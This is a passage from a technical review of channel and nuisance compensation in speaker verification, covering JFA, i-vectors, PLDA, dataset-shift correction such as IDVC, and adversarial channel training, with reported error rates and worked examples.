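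But adding this information back hardly helped. The EER on the 2006 data did not change, even though Dehak had fitted the combination's weights on 2006 data. On the 2008 data it fell from 4.21% to 3.95%, while the detection cost rose slightly. The 2008 error rates of the speaker factors, the combination and standard JFA differ in steps of about 0.26 points, which suggests that there were about 380 genuine trials and that the improvement came from just one. If the two scores had been independent evidence, again with bell curves of equal width, the combination should have reached about 1.2% in 2006 and 3.2% in 2008. So most of the speaker information in *x* was probably also in *y*.

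To see how this can happen, suppose supervectors have two numbers and, after training, *V* covers only the first and *U* only the second. Anna's voice adds 1 to the first number and 0.4 to the second, and her phone adds *c* to the second. Ignoring the pull of the bell-curve assumption, JFA gives her *y* = 1 and *x* = *c* + 0.4. The channel factor of every call she makes includes the extra 0.4, so *x* helps to recognise her. This adds nothing to what *y* already contains if the second number in everybody's voice is 0.4 times the first, but if it varies independently, discarding *x* loses useful information about the speaker. Dehak's combined scores suggest that the real case was closer to the redundant one.

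An EER below 50% could also arise if people tended to call from their own phones, because a pure channel measurement would then link some of each person's calls without using the voice. But evidence about the phone would be largely new to a system that had tried to exclude it, so the combination should then have helped more than it did.

*U* also captured variation from neither the speaker nor the channel. In *Within-Session Variability Modelling for Factor Analysis Speaker Verification*, Vogt, Pelecanos and colleagues begin with an earlier finding that channel factors made verification worse when enrolment and test recordings lasted 20 seconds or less. Training *U* on recordings of the same short length restored the benefit. A handset distorts speech the same way regardless of call length, so *U* should not have depended on length. They suspected that it had picked up the particular sounds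 spoken, which average out over a full conversation but not over ten seconds. When they added a separate term for variation within a recording, the EER with 20-second recordings fell from 12.8% to 12.0%. The gain is small, and they trained the new term without re-estimating the others, but the dependence on length is hard to explain if *U* contains only channel effects.

A researcher can apply the same kind of test to concept erasure. If an eraser *r* changes a vector *v* into *r*(*v*), the discarded part is *v* − *r*(*v*), and the researcher can train a classifier to predict the wanted attribute from it. For the biographies, the classifier would test whether the part deleted as gender also predicts profession. It will to some extent whenever gender and profession are correlated, so a fair test compares people of the same gender, just as Dehak's would ideally have compared calls from the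 same type of phone. If the discarded part still predicts profession, the researcher can add it back to see whether the loss matters.

The part that is kept also needs to be tested for information that should have been removed. In JFA, the speaker factors *y* also still contained channel effects, since they gave the best results when WCCN was applied to reduce those effects.

### I-vectors

Dehak first tried to recover the lost information by combining scores, and then gave up the early separation altogether. Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011), in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, replace the speaker and channel terms with a single one:

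*M* = *m* + *Tw*

The columns of *T* are the main directions in which recordings differ, for whatever reason, and *w* is the i-vector. The training algorithm for *T* is the same as for *V*, except that it treats every recording as if it came from a different speaker, so the differences between one person's calls no longer cancel out. This also made more data usable, because *T* could be trained on speakers with two recordings. Their JFA training took only speakers with at least five, which excluded nearly everyone in the large Fisher collection.

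The i-vector of a recording is the most probable value of *w* given its frames:

*w* = (*I* + *T*′Σ⁻¹*NT*)⁻¹ *T*′Σ⁻¹*F*

*N* is the number of frames that belong to each cloud of the background model, *F* is the sum of those frames' differences from the cloud's mean, and Σ contains the variances that *T* does not explain. With one cloud, one feature, and *T* and Σ both equal to 1, a recording of *n* frames that differ from the mean by *d* on average has *w* = *nd*/(1 + *n*). One frame moves *w* halfway to *d*, and 99 frames move it 99% of the way. The actual system uses the formula to reduce a supervector of 122,880 numbers to 400.

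Senoussaoui, Kenny and colleagues note in *An i-vector Extractor Suitable for Speaker Recognition* that i-vector extraction does not distinguish between speaker and channel effects, so the classifier must handle the channel. This is easier when each i-vector has 400 numbers, because the within-speaker covariance is small enough to estimate and invert. Dehak applied WCCN, LDA and NAP to the i-vectors and scored them with an SVM. The table shows EERs for English calls by women.

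| Method | 2006 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| JFA, without *Dz* | 1.74% | 3.68% |
| I-vectors, no compensation | 3.29% | 5.33% |
| I-vectors, WCCN | 1.87% | 4.73% |
| I-vectors, LDA to 200 dimensions, then WCCN | 2.05% | 3.95% |
| I-vectors, NAP with 150 directions deleted, then WCCN | 1.83% | 4.73% |

WCCN removed 43% of the errors on the 2006 data but only 11% on the 2008 data. Dehak and colleagues say the second reduction was smaller because the covariance, which they estimated on data from 2004 and 2005, did not suit the 2008 calls. They also chose their settings using the 2006 data, so the 2008 results are the better guide to how WCCN performs on new data.

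Further results on the 2006 data separate the effects of rescaling and deletion. LDA lowered the EER from 3.29% to 2.38% while keeping all 400 dimensions. Such a transformation is reversible, so the vectors lost no information about the channel. Reducing them to 350 dimensions lowered the EER only slightly more, to 2.25%, and at 100 dimensions it rose to 2.84%. With NAP alone, deleting 10 directions gave an EER of 2.92% and deleting 250 gave 2.19%, but deleting 300 gave 2.83%. Deleting the last 50 directions undid more than half of the gain, presumably because they varied little within speakers and a lot between them.

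These results do not show that the speaker information recovered from the channel factors caused any improvement. JFA still had the lowest EER on these English trials in both years. When the trials also included other languages, i-vectors with WCCN did better in 2006, with an EER of 2.76% against 3.84% for JFA, but JFA did better in 2008.

JFA also performed well where data were scarce. Senoussaoui and colleagues tested women's interviews in which the enrolment and test microphones differed. They had about ten times as much telephone speech as microphone speech for training. Estimating LDA and WCCN from the microphone speech alone gave an EER of 5.18%. Pooling the microphone and telephone speech gave 6.44%, and a weighted average of the two sets of covariances gave 4.57%. JFA reached 3.97%, and combining it with an i-vector system gave 3.44%.

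### Stretched vectors

All these i-vector systems compared vectors by their cosine, which ignores their length. Dehak, Dehak and colleagues (2009) argue in *Support Vector Machines versus Fast Scoring in the Low-Dimensional Total Variability Space* that ignoring length helps because channel effects stretch the vector, and classical linear techniques can't compensate for the stretching. The 2011 article illustrates the stretching with five women's i-vectors, reduced to two dimensions by LDA. Each woman's recordings spread outwards from the origin, even after WCCN.

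Suppose one phone doubles the length of every i-vector. Anna's moves from (3, 1) to (6, 2), and Ben's from (−1, 2) to (−2, 4). Anna's two vectors differ by (3, 1) and Ben's by (−1, 2), so there is no common offset to subtract. NAP would have to delete both directions, which would leave nothing in this two-dimensional example. No other matrix can help either, because *A*(2*w*) = 2*Aw* for any matrix *A* and vector *w*. Length normalization, which divides each vector by its own length, solves the problem by making Anna's two vectors coincide, and likewise Ben's. It is nonlinear because the divisor is different for each vector. Comparing vectors by their cosine has the same effect.

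Dehak and colleagues say it is "believed" that session and channel affect the i-vector's length. Predicting the phone from the length alone would test this directly. The recording's duration probably affects the length too. In the formula above, *w* stays closer to zero when there are few frames, so a short recording tends to have a shorter i-vector on any phone.

The simplest system dropped the SVM and used the cosine between two compensated i-vectors as the score. The comparison below uses English calls from NIST's 2008 evaluation. The JFA model included *Dz*, and both i-vector systems used LDA followed by WCCN.

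| Speech for enrolment and test | JFA | I-vectors, SVM | I-vectors, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, full conversations | 3.17% | 3.68% | 2.90% |
| Men, full conversations | 2.64% | 1.28% | 1.12% |
| Women, 10 seconds each | 16.01% | 14.68% | 12.19% |
| Men, 10 seconds each | 15.20% | 12.04% | 11.09% |

For women's full conversations, the advantage of cosine scoring over JFA is again about one genuine trial. The results with ten seconds of speech are more convincing, but Dehak and colleagues found them hard to explain. One possibility was that 400 factors need less speech to estimate than a full JFA model does. But a smaller JFA model with 400 factors in total also did worse than cosine scoring, so they tentatively credited cosine scoring on i-vectors.

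### Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis

*Bayesian Speaker Verification with Heavy-Tailed Priors* (Kenny, 2010) accounted for the channel when scoring a pair of i-vectors, instead of removing it from each vector. It used probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which models each i-vector as the sum of an average, a part shared by all of a speaker's recordings, and a part that changes from one recording to the next. PLDA calculates how probable the pair is if both i-vectors come from one speaker, and so have the same speaker part, and how probable it is if they come from different speakers and each has its own. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second.

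With a single coordinate, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and with bell curves for both parts, the score for values *a* and *b* is

−½ log(1 − ρ²) + [2ρ*ab* − ρ²(*a*² + *b*²)] / [2(1 − ρ²)],

where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between speakers. Suppose that two recordings have the values 1 and −1. If ρ is 0.9, the coordinate is a reliable guide to the speaker, and the mismatch makes the one-speaker hypothesis about 3,500 times less probable relative to the other. If ρ is 0.1, the same mismatch multiplies the odds by 0.90, which hardly matters. The model also takes account of how unusual a match is. With ρ at 0.9, two values of 1 multiply the odds by 3.7, and two values of 2 multiply them by 15. With many coordinates, one can choose the axes so that the total score is a sum of such terms.

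NAP requires deciding in advance whether a direction belongs to the channel, and an error in that decision is permanent. PLDA keeps every direction but gives unreliable ones a small weight. Like JFA, it assumes that speaker and channel effects are independent and add up, but it averages over all the ways of dividing a vector between the two, without choosing one division and discarding a part.

Kenny found that bell curves work well but that distributions with heavier tails, which allow for more extreme values, work better. The heavier-tailed distributions also seemed to make a separate normalization of the scores unnecessary, but they make the model more complicated. Garcia-Romero and Espy-Wilson (2011), in *Analysis of i-vector length normalization in speaker recognition systems*, found a simpler method. They normalized the length of the i-vectors and then applied PLDA with ordinary bell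 curves, which performed as well as the heavy-tailed version on telephone speech from NIST's 2010 evaluation. *Analysis of Length Normalization in End-to-End Speaker Verification System* (2018) describes length normalization as the de facto standard step before such models.

Dividing an i-vector by its length removes any channel information that only the length contained. PLDA itself changes only the score, so a probe trained on the i-vectors that go into it can predict the phone as well as it could without PLDA.

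## Compensation meets new datasets and languages, 2012 to 2022

WCCN, LDA and PLDA learn which differences to ignore from a large collection of recordings, so how well they work depends on how closely later calls resemble that collection. Vaquero (2012), in *Dataset shift in PLDA based speaker verification*, noted that a large matched collection is not always available in real applications. Dataset shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to fit a method and the data it is later applied to. A year later, a benchmark showed how much dataset shift could hurt performance even when both sets of data were telephone calls.

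### The Domain Adaptation Challenge

MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed the Domain Adaptation Challenge, and researchers worked on it at a Johns Hopkins University workshop in summer 2013. Shum, Reynolds and colleagues (2014) set out the task in *Unsupervised Clustering Approaches for Domain Adaptation in Speaker Recognition Systems*. The test calls came from NIST's 2010 evaluation and formed 7,169 same-speaker trials and about 409,000 different-speaker trials. The two training sets were similar in size. Mixer, the matched set, had 36,470 recordings of 3,790 speakers from NIST's earlier evaluations. Switchboard, the older set, had 33,039 recordings of 3,114 speakers.

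In *Dataset Shift Compensation in Machine Learning*, an IBM patent application, Aronowitz (2016) reports an equal error rate of 2.41% for a back end trained on Mixer and 8.20% for one trained on Switchboard, with the same i-vectors. The back end is all the processing after an i-vector is extracted, here LDA, WCCN, length normalization and PLDA. Both back ends modelled within-speaker variation, using about ten recordings per speaker. In *Improving Speaker Recognition Performance in the Domain Adaptation Challenge*, Garcia-Romero, Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to changes in telephone systems over the years.

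Part of the trouble was how the data was centred. Before length normalization, the system subtracts the average i-vector of its training set. If new calls have a different average, their vectors all end up on one side of the origin. Suppose two speakers should be at (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. If the centre is off by 3 along the first axis, they land at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.8.

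Aronowitz measured this effect by centring the test calls on their own averages, which the challenge did not allow. With covariances from Switchboard, this lowered the EER from 8.20% to 3.96%, while centring on Mixer's average lowered it only to 7.03%. With covariances from Mixer, the EER was 2.27% with the test data's own average and 2.41% with Mixer's. The slightly wrong centre therefore raised the EER by about 3 points with Switchboard's covariances but by only 0.14 with Mixer's. An error in the centre does little harm if the back end gives little weight to the direction of the error.

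The Switchboard back end gave such directions too much weight. Switchboard consists of several collections, some from landlines and some from mobile phones. Glembek, Ma and colleagues point out in *Domain Adaptation via Within-Class Covariance Correction in I-Vector Based Speaker Recognition Systems* that no speaker appears in more than one collection. The training algorithm therefore counts differences between collections as differences between speakers, never as differences between one speaker's calls. Suppose that, along some direction, one speaker's calls have a variance of 0.5, the speakers within a collection have a variance of 1, and the averages of the collections have a variance of 3. The algorithm calculates a between-speaker variance of 1 + 3 = 4 and a ratio of between-speaker to within-speaker variance of 4/0.5 = 8, so LDA treats the direction as highly informative about identity.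 The same problem arises when Anna always calls from the desk phone and Ben from the mobile, but here it involves thousands of speakers.

### Projecting out the differences between datasets

Aronowitz (2014), in *Inter dataset variability compensation for speaker recognition*, concluded that a shift of the i-vectors was the main cause of the extra errors, and used NAP to remove it. The method, IDVC for short, has five steps:

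1. Divide the development data into subsets that are each fairly uniform. Aronowitz took the six published parts of Switchboard and split each by sex, which gave 12 subsets.
2. Average the i-vectors in each subset.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these averages to find the directions along which they differ most.
4. Project those directions out of every i-vector, including those of the enrolment and test calls.
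5. Train the back end on the projected vectors.

The original NAP recipe compares recordings of one speaker, whereas IDVC compares groups of different people. IDVC needs no speaker labels for the projection and no data from the new domain, but it assumes that the next dataset will differ from the old ones in much the same way as the old ones differ from each other. This assumption worked well in the challenge, where IDVC lowered the EER from 8.20% to 3.75% with Switchboard data alone. Aronowitz then added eight averages from unlabelled Mixer calls, which lowered it only to 3.48%, so most of the useful directions could already be found from the parts of Switchboard.

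Two alternatives did worse. Deleting the directions in which i-vectors vary most overall gave an EER of 7.42%. Source normalization, which computes the between-speaker covariance within each dataset and averages the results, gave 5.33%. The size of the gain from IDVC depends on the set-up. A later variant in *Improving out-domain plda speaker verification using unsupervised Inter-dataset variability compensation approach* improved the EER by a little over 10%.

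In concept-erasure terms, IDVC erases the label "which dataset". If step 4 deletes every direction that the averages span, all the subsets then have the same average, a condition that *LEACE* later proved equivalent to linear guardedness. The condition holds only for the recordings used to compute the averages, and length normalization, a nonlinear step later in the back end, can make the averages differ again.

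The number of subsets limits how many directions the method can find. The deviations of *K* averages from their common mean add up to zero, so they span at most *K* − 1 directions. Six subsets that each mixed men and women gave five directions and an EER of 4.22%, while two subsets, one of landline and one of mobile calls, gave one direction and an EER of 5.28%.

The largest difference among the 12 averages was between men and women. Deleting only the direction of that difference made the EER slightly worse, and the improvement came from deleting the directions after it. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how far apart the averages are along them, and it cannot distinguish properties of the telephone from properties of the speaker. The speaker's sex became a "dataset" difference here because step 1 had sorted the recordings by sex.

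### Removing differences in spread

Two datasets with the same average can still differ in how widely one speaker's calls scatter. Aronowitz (2014), in *Compensating Inter-Dataset Variability in PLDA Hyper-Parameters for Robust Speaker Recognition*, extended the method to such differences. It first estimates a within-speaker covariance *W*ᵢ for each of the *n* subsets. It then rescales the space so that the average of these matrices is the identity, which means that the within-speaker variance, averaged over the subsets, is 1 in every direction. The directions to delete are the leading eigenvectors of

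Ω = (1/*n*) Σ *W*ᵢ².

Suppose two subsets have within-speaker variances of 0.5 and 1.5 along one axis, and 0.9 and 1.1 along another. Both pairs average 1, so after the rescaling, ranking directions by average variance cannot distinguish the axes. The averages of the squared variances are 1.25 and 1.01, so IDVC deletes the first axis, where the variances differ more between subsets. The derivation presents Ω as a measure of how much the variance along a direction changes between subsets. Strictly, Ω also counts changes in how that direction correlates with others, which are sensible to remove too. The same calculation works for the between-speaker covariances, and the projection deletes all the directions found this way, along with those from the averages.

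The table gives the EERs that Aronowitz reports for back ends trained only on Switchboard. The averages contributed ten directions when there were 12 subsets, five when there were six, and one when there were two.

| Directions deleted | 12 subsets | 6 subsets | 2 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 3.75% | 4.22% | 5.28% |
| Averages, 50 within-speaker | 3.09% | 3.05% | 3.38% |
| Averages, 30 within-speaker, 30 between-speaker | 3.15% | 3.00% | 3.30% |
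| Average, 25 from the total covariance | – | – | 3.49% |

The projection in the last row needs no speaker labels, because the total covariance is computed without regard to who is speaking, and the result is still close to the best. Two subsets give only one direction from their averages but can give many more from their covariances, which probably explains why the gap between the columns nearly closes. The figures are probably a little optimistic, since they are selected results on the test trials, but any number of covariance directions between about 50 and 150 worked well.

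The projection also deleted information about speakers. When Aronowitz applied it to the matched Mixer back end, which had little shift to correct, the EER rose from 2.41% to 2.45% with directions from Switchboard and to 2.60% with directions from both collections. Removing up to about 50 covariance directions made no clear difference to the Mixer back end, but removing more did significant harm. Past about 150, the Switchboard and Mixer back ends had roughly the same error rate, which rose as more directions were removed. By then the projection had probably removed most of the mismatch that affects scores.

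### Correcting the covariance

Glembek and colleagues used the same differences between datasets but did not project them out. They computed the covariance of the dataset averages, Σ(datasets), and added a multiple of it to the within-speaker covariance before LDA:

*W*(new) = *W* + α Σ(datasets).

They usually set α to 10 and found that its exact value hardly mattered once it was large enough. In the example with a misleading ratio of 8, the within-speaker variance becomes 0.5 + 10 × 3 = 30.5, so the ratio drops to 0.13 and LDA discards the direction. If the same speakers had appeared in all the collections, the ratio would have been 1/3.5, or 0.29, so the correction is deliberately too strong. It relies on the assumption that the directions of dataset shift contain no useful speaker information, which the results on Mixer suggest is only approximately true.

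On the women's trials of the challenge, the correction with the 12 Switchboard subsets lowered the EER from 9.94% to 5.04%. Glembek and colleagues then grouped unlabelled Mixer calls automatically and used the group averages instead. The EER was 7.93% with one group, 8.07% with two, 3.57% with four and 2.91% with eight. They suspected that with two groups the algorithm had placed the averages between the real clusters, which produced the wrong directions. A correction computed from the true speaker labels gave an EER of 2.41%.

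A second experiment supports Glembek and colleagues' explanation of why Switchboard caused problems for the back end. It used speech from RATS, a US defence research programme, which had sent the same recordings through several noisy communication channels. Each speaker therefore appeared on many channels, and the ordinary within-speaker covariance already included the differences between channels. As expected, the correction made almost no difference when they based it on the training channels, with an EER of 14.85% against 14.87%. Adding the average of two hours of unlabelled speech from the new channel lowered the EER to 12.24%. When one of the six enrolment recordings also came from that channel, the EER fell from 12.66% to 8.07%. The EER was 6.26% on channels in the training data, so one extra direction recovered only part of the loss.

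### Keeping the shift and modelling it

*Inter dataset variability modeling for speaker recognition* (Aronowitz, 2017) also replaced deletion with a correction term, added to PLDA's within-speaker covariance to represent how much that covariance varies between datasets. This method outperformed the extended IDVC. It gives less weight to a direction that is unreliable in some datasets but keeps any speaker information the direction contains.

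Joint PLDA, from Ferrer (2017), in *Joint Probabilistic Linear Discriminant Analysis*, goes further and gives the nuisance its own label. It writes each vector *m* as

*m* = *Vy* + *Ux* + *z*,

where all recordings of one speaker share *y*, all recordings with the same channel label share *x*, whoever is speaking, and *z* belongs to the single recording. The label can be a type of channel, a language or a style of speech. Standard PLDA would give every recording its own *x*. Training needs the labels, but scoring does not. The score compares the same two hypotheses as in standard PLDA, but under each one it averages over the possibility that the recordings share a channel and the possibility that they don't.

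Suppose a coordinate has a variance of 1, of which 0.5 comes from the speaker, 0.4 from the language and 0.1 from the individual recording, and that two recordings have the values 1 and −1. If both are in the same language, two recordings of one speaker can differ only in the recording part, so the odds that they share a speaker fall by a factor of about 2,000. If the languages differ, the language part can also explain the difference, and the odds fall only by a factor of 2.4. Other coordinates often indicate whether the languages match, and the averaging gives the more likely case more weight. Joint PLDA thus relies on traces of the language that an eraser would try to delete.

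Engineers can also refit the model to calls from the new domain if they have enough of them. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for I-Vector Speaker Recognition*, Garcia-Romero, McCree and colleagues (2014) used the Switchboard back end to sort unlabelled Mixer calls into groups, treated each group as a speaker, and mixed the resulting covariances with the old ones. This closed 85% of the gap between the two back ends, even though the automatic procedure found 2,911 speakers and there were 3,790. The result is about as good as that of the extended IDVC, which used no Mixer calls.

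### Language and gender in neural vectors

The shift was larger in NIST's 2016 evaluation, where participants had mainly English speech for training and the test calls were in Tagalog and Cantonese. In *On robustness of unsupervised domain adaptation for speaker recognition*, Bousquet and Rouvier tested x-vectors on these calls with a back end trained mostly on English. The EER was 20.96% for Tagalog and 6.89% for Cantonese. They had 2,272 unlabelled recordings from the new domain to adapt with.

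The simplest step, subtracting each dataset's average vector from all its vectors, was also the most useful. When Bousquet and Rouvier added it to four existing adaptation methods, the EER fell by 20% to 51%. One of the four, CORAL, transforms the training vectors so that their covariance matches that of the new domain. For Cantonese, its EER was 8.55% without the step, worse than with no adaptation, and 4.16% with it. Bousquet and Rouvier's own method subtracts the averages, then stretches the training vectors along directions in which the new data vary more. Its EER was 10.31% for Tagalog and 3.31% for Cantonese. The subtraction is essentially cepstral mean subtraction applied to whole recordings, and it has the same risk of removing a real average difference between two groups of speakers.

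In *Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch*, Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of deleting different attributes with NAP. They tested vectors from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, on NIST's 2021 evaluation, which includes pairs of recordings in different languages. The table shows the EERs with a single PLDA model, before and after they fine-tuned the network on ten-second segments of speech.

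| Directions deleted | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.16% | 10.02% |
| Two directions of greatest variation | 10.07% | 9.94% |
| Gender | 9.71% | 8.51% |
| Language | 9.90% | 9.48% |
| Dataset | 10.12% | 9.58% |

Deleting language helped a little and deleting gender helped more, although the evaluation was known for its language mismatch. Silnova and colleagues had no clear explanation for the large gain after fine-tuning. Part of the reason may be that every trial in the evaluation compared voices of the same gender. Gender differs greatly between speakers in the training data, so PLDA counts a match in gender as evidence of identity, which it was not in these trials. In a system that has to reject impostors of the other sex, deleting gender would remove useful evidence. The same deletion had slightly raised the error in the Switchboard experiment, so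 whether gender is a nuisance depends on the trials.

Silnova and colleagues found that modelling the language worked better than deleting it. They trained separate PLDA models for English, Cantonese and Mandarin, and weighted each model's score by how well the model fitted the two vectors. Before fine-tuning, this lowered the EER from 10.16% to 8.76%, compared with 9.90% for deleting the language. Deleting gender as well brought it to 8.38%.

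More recent work has tried to separate the effect of language from that of the speakers. Standard tests use different people for each language, so a higher error in one language may be partly due to the speakers. *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages (2026)* introduces a test that uses the same bilingual speakers for both languages. Differences between speakers contributed to the loss of accuracy, but the language mismatch was the main factor.

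For the TidyVoice challenge of 2026, Hosseini-Kivanani estimated the language projection described earlier from development recordings in 40 languages. The evaluation used 38 other languages, with no language labels. The relative improvement was 19% on the development recordings but only 6% on the unseen languages. These figures use different measures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the directions reflect what happens whenever a speaker changes language and others are specific to the languages and speakers in the development set. Another entry, *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge (2026)*, trained the network against a language classifier.

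### Fitting a projection to the right data

A deleted subspace reflects the differences within the data used to estimate it, so it may not fit new data even when the nuisance has the same name there. In *On Leveraging Conversational Data for Building a Text Dependent Speaker Verification System*, Aronowitz and Barkan tested recordings from Wells Fargo, a US bank, in which customers repeated a fixed string of ten digits over landlines and mobile phones. Estimating the NAP directions and the background model from the bank's own recordings, rather than from NIST's telephone conversations, roughly halved the EER. Because the background model changed too, the improvement can't all be attributed to NAP.

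Matched data helped only when there was enough of it. Aronowitz and Barkan also built an i-vector system on NIST data and re-estimated only its LDA and WCCN from the bank's recordings. With 200 of the bank's speakers, the EER rose from 2.63% to 2.73%. When they swapped the development and test speakers, which gave them 550 speakers to learn from, the EER fell from 2.82% to 2.54%.

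## Training against a channel classifier, 2018 to 2026

The methods described so far correct a finished vector or the score computed from it. With neural networks, engineers could instead train the network that produces the vector to leave the channel out. They usually used the x-vector network, which *Channel Adversarial Training for Speaker Verification and Diarization* (Luu, Bell and Renals, 2019) describes. Its first layers process the frames, and each layer combines a longer stretch of speech than the one before. A pooling step then takes the mean and variance of every unit over the whole recording, so the number of values no longer depends on the recording's length. The remaining layers use these values to pick the right speaker from the thousands in the training data. After training, engineers discard the output and keep an inner layer, often of 512 numbers, as the speaker vector.

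Nothing in this training removes channel effects. If a speaker in the training data always used the same phone, the model can identify the speaker by recognising the phone. Luu and colleagues note that PLDA improves verification with x-vectors, as it did with i-vectors, and take this as a sign that x-vectors still contain unwanted variation.

### An encoder and two classifiers

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts the nuisance from the vector. The part of the network that produces the vector, the encoder, learns to minimise

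*L* = *L*(speaker) − λ *L*(nuisance).

Both terms are cross-entropies, which are high when a classifier gives the right answer a low probability. The encoder's objective is therefore better met when the speaker classifier succeeds and the adversary fails, and λ sets how much the adversary's failure counts. The adversary minimises *L*(nuisance).

A device called gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, trains all three parts together. It is a layer between the encoder and the adversary that passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Fang, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Channel Adversarial Training for Cross-Channel Text-Independent Speaker Recognition*, write out the resulting updates. With step size η, and with *e*, *s* and *a* for the parameters of the encoder, speaker classifier and adversary, they are

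*e* ← *e* − η (∂*L*(speaker)/∂*e* − λ ∂*L*(nuisance)/∂*e*)

*s* ← *s* − η ∂*L*(speaker)/∂*s*

*a* ← *a* − η ∂*L*(nuisance)/∂*a*

### What an ideal adversary would guarantee

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Channel Effects for Synthetic Voice Spoofing Countermeasure Systems*, expect the vectors to be free of channel information once this training reaches equilibrium. That is nearly right for an ideal adversary, meaning one of unlimited flexibility that reaches its optimum after every change to the encoder. Its loss would equal *H*(*z*|*h*), the uncertainty about the nuisance *z* that remains for somebody who knows the vector *h*. Without the vector the uncertainty is *H*(*z*), and the difference between the two is the mutual information *I*(*h*; *z*). Apart from a constant, the encoder would then minimise

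*L*(speaker) + λ *I*(*h*; *z*).

The mutual information between the vector and the nuisance is zero only if the two are independent, which is nonlinear guardedness. The equilibrium satisfies this condition if the encoder can make them independent without increasing the speaker classifier's loss. Otherwise, the encoder balances that loss against the mutual information.

The training data can make it impossible to remove channel information without losing speaker information. Fang and colleagues trained on 37,557 speakers recorded through the codec Speex and 38,046 recorded through the codec SILK. Their method has an advantage over NAP and WCCN in that it doesn't need any speaker to appear under both codecs. But if each speaker used only one codec, any vector that identifies the training speakers also reveals the codec. If the codecs are also equally common, keeping the codec information adds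 λ ln 2 to the encoder's loss, while removing it adds at least ln 2, because the speaker classifier can no longer rule out half of the speakers. With λ below 1, even training against an ideal adversary would leave the codec information in the vector. Fang and colleagues obtained their best results with λ = 1, where the two increases can be equal in this simplified case.

Real adversaries are also far from ideal. Many are small (Luu and colleagues used one hidden layer), and training against them can remove only what they detect. A linear adversary misses a phone that changes only the spread of a coordinate. *SISER* (2026), which uses adversarial training to remove speaker identity from emotion recognition, criticizes earlier shallow classifiers for this limitation. It adds that gradient reversal trains for poor classification without specifying how the classifier should fail, even though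 a classifier that is always wrong on a two-way question is as informative as one that is always right.

Joint training causes a separate problem because the adversary has always been trained on an earlier version of the encoder. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for the desk phone and −1 for the mobile, and the adversary has learned that positive means desk phone. The reversed gradient pushes desk-phone vectors down and mobile vectors up until they swap places. The adversary is now wrong on every call, so it learns the opposite rule, and the encoder swaps the vectors back. The adversary's accuracy may average 50% over many steps, even though the coordinate identifies the phone perfectly at either end of each swing.

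The adversary can also stop working. If it gives every answer the same probability whatever the input, its accuracy is at chance for any encoder. Its gradient with respect to the vector is then zero, so it no longer trains the encoder.

### Two segments from one recording

Luu and colleagues wanted vectors that ignore differences between individual recordings, a goal that requires no channel labels. Their adversary receives two vectors side by side and predicts whether they come from the same recording. For each speaker in a training batch, they picked two segments from one recording and a third from another, to make one same-recording pair and one different-recording pair.

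All the segments being compared have to come from one speaker. In random pairs, two segments of the same recording would usually share a voice, and segments of different recordings usually would not. The adversary could then classify most pairs by checking whether the voices match, and the reversed gradient would remove information about the speaker. When every pair shares a speaker, the adversary has to rely on the other differences between that person's recordings, much like the within-speaker differences that NAP uses.

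Training did not converge when every part started from random values, so Luu and colleagues attached the adversary to a baseline network that was already trained. As a control, they also trained the baseline further without an adversary. The table gives the EERs on VoxCeleb and on CALLHOME, a collection of telephone calls. On CALLHOME, they also tried an adversary that predicted which of three groups of training data a segment came from.

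| Training | VoxCeleb, cosine | VoxCeleb, PLDA | CALLHOME, all pairs, cosine | CALLHOME, all pairs, PLDA | CALLHOME, same call, cosine | CALLHOME, same call, PLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.94% | 3.87% | 19.09% | 16.19% | 28.51% | 20.47% |
| Further training, no adversary | 5.83% | 3.92% | 20.32% | 17.75% | 29.55% | 22.43% |
| Dataset adversary | – | – | 19.45% | 16.30% | 26.71% | 20.55% |
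| Same-recording adversary | 4.21% | 2.98% | 21.11% | 15.65% | 26.30% | 19.01% |

On VoxCeleb the adversary removed 29% of the errors with cosine scoring and 23% with PLDA, and the control shows that extra training alone doesn't explain this. On CALLHOME it helped in three of the four comparisons, but the cosine EER over all pairs rose from 19.09% to 21.11%. Luu and colleagues call this interesting but don't explain it. One likely reason is that most CALLHOME speakers appear in only one call. Two segments from the same speaker therefore usually share a channel, while segments from different speakers usually don't, so channel information helps to tell speakers apart. It helps much less when both segments come from the same call, and the cosine EER fell for those pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the all-pairs EER fell with PLDA, and further training without an adversary accounts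 for 1.2 points of the roughly 2-point rise.

Luu and colleagues did not train a new classifier on the finished vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier could still match segments to recordings. PLDA still lowered the VoxCeleb EER from 4.21% to 2.98%, which, by their own reasoning about x-vectors, indicates that some unwanted variation survived.

### Lower error rates with the channel left in

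Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a better task score doesn't mean the channel information has been removed. They compared three networks trained to tell real speech from synthetic speech. They passed the recordings through simulated recording devices, ten of which they used in training. The first network was trained on the altered recordings without a channel classifier. The second also had a channel classifier with gradient reversal. The third had the same classifier without the reversal, so its encoder learned to make the channel easier to predict.

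On the ten familiar devices, the average EER was 38.14% for the original network, trained only on unaltered speech. It fell to 4.43% with altered recordings alone, 3.92% with the adversary added, and 4.29% with the classifier that encouraged channel information. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the varied training data, and it made little difference whether the network was trained to discard channel information or keep it. On two unfamiliar devices, altered recordings alone gave the lowest error of the three methods. The adversary had the lowest error on two other datasets, with 14.38% on one of them against 16.25% for altered recordings alone, so it may have contributed something. Zhang and colleagues did not test any of the networks with a retrained probe.

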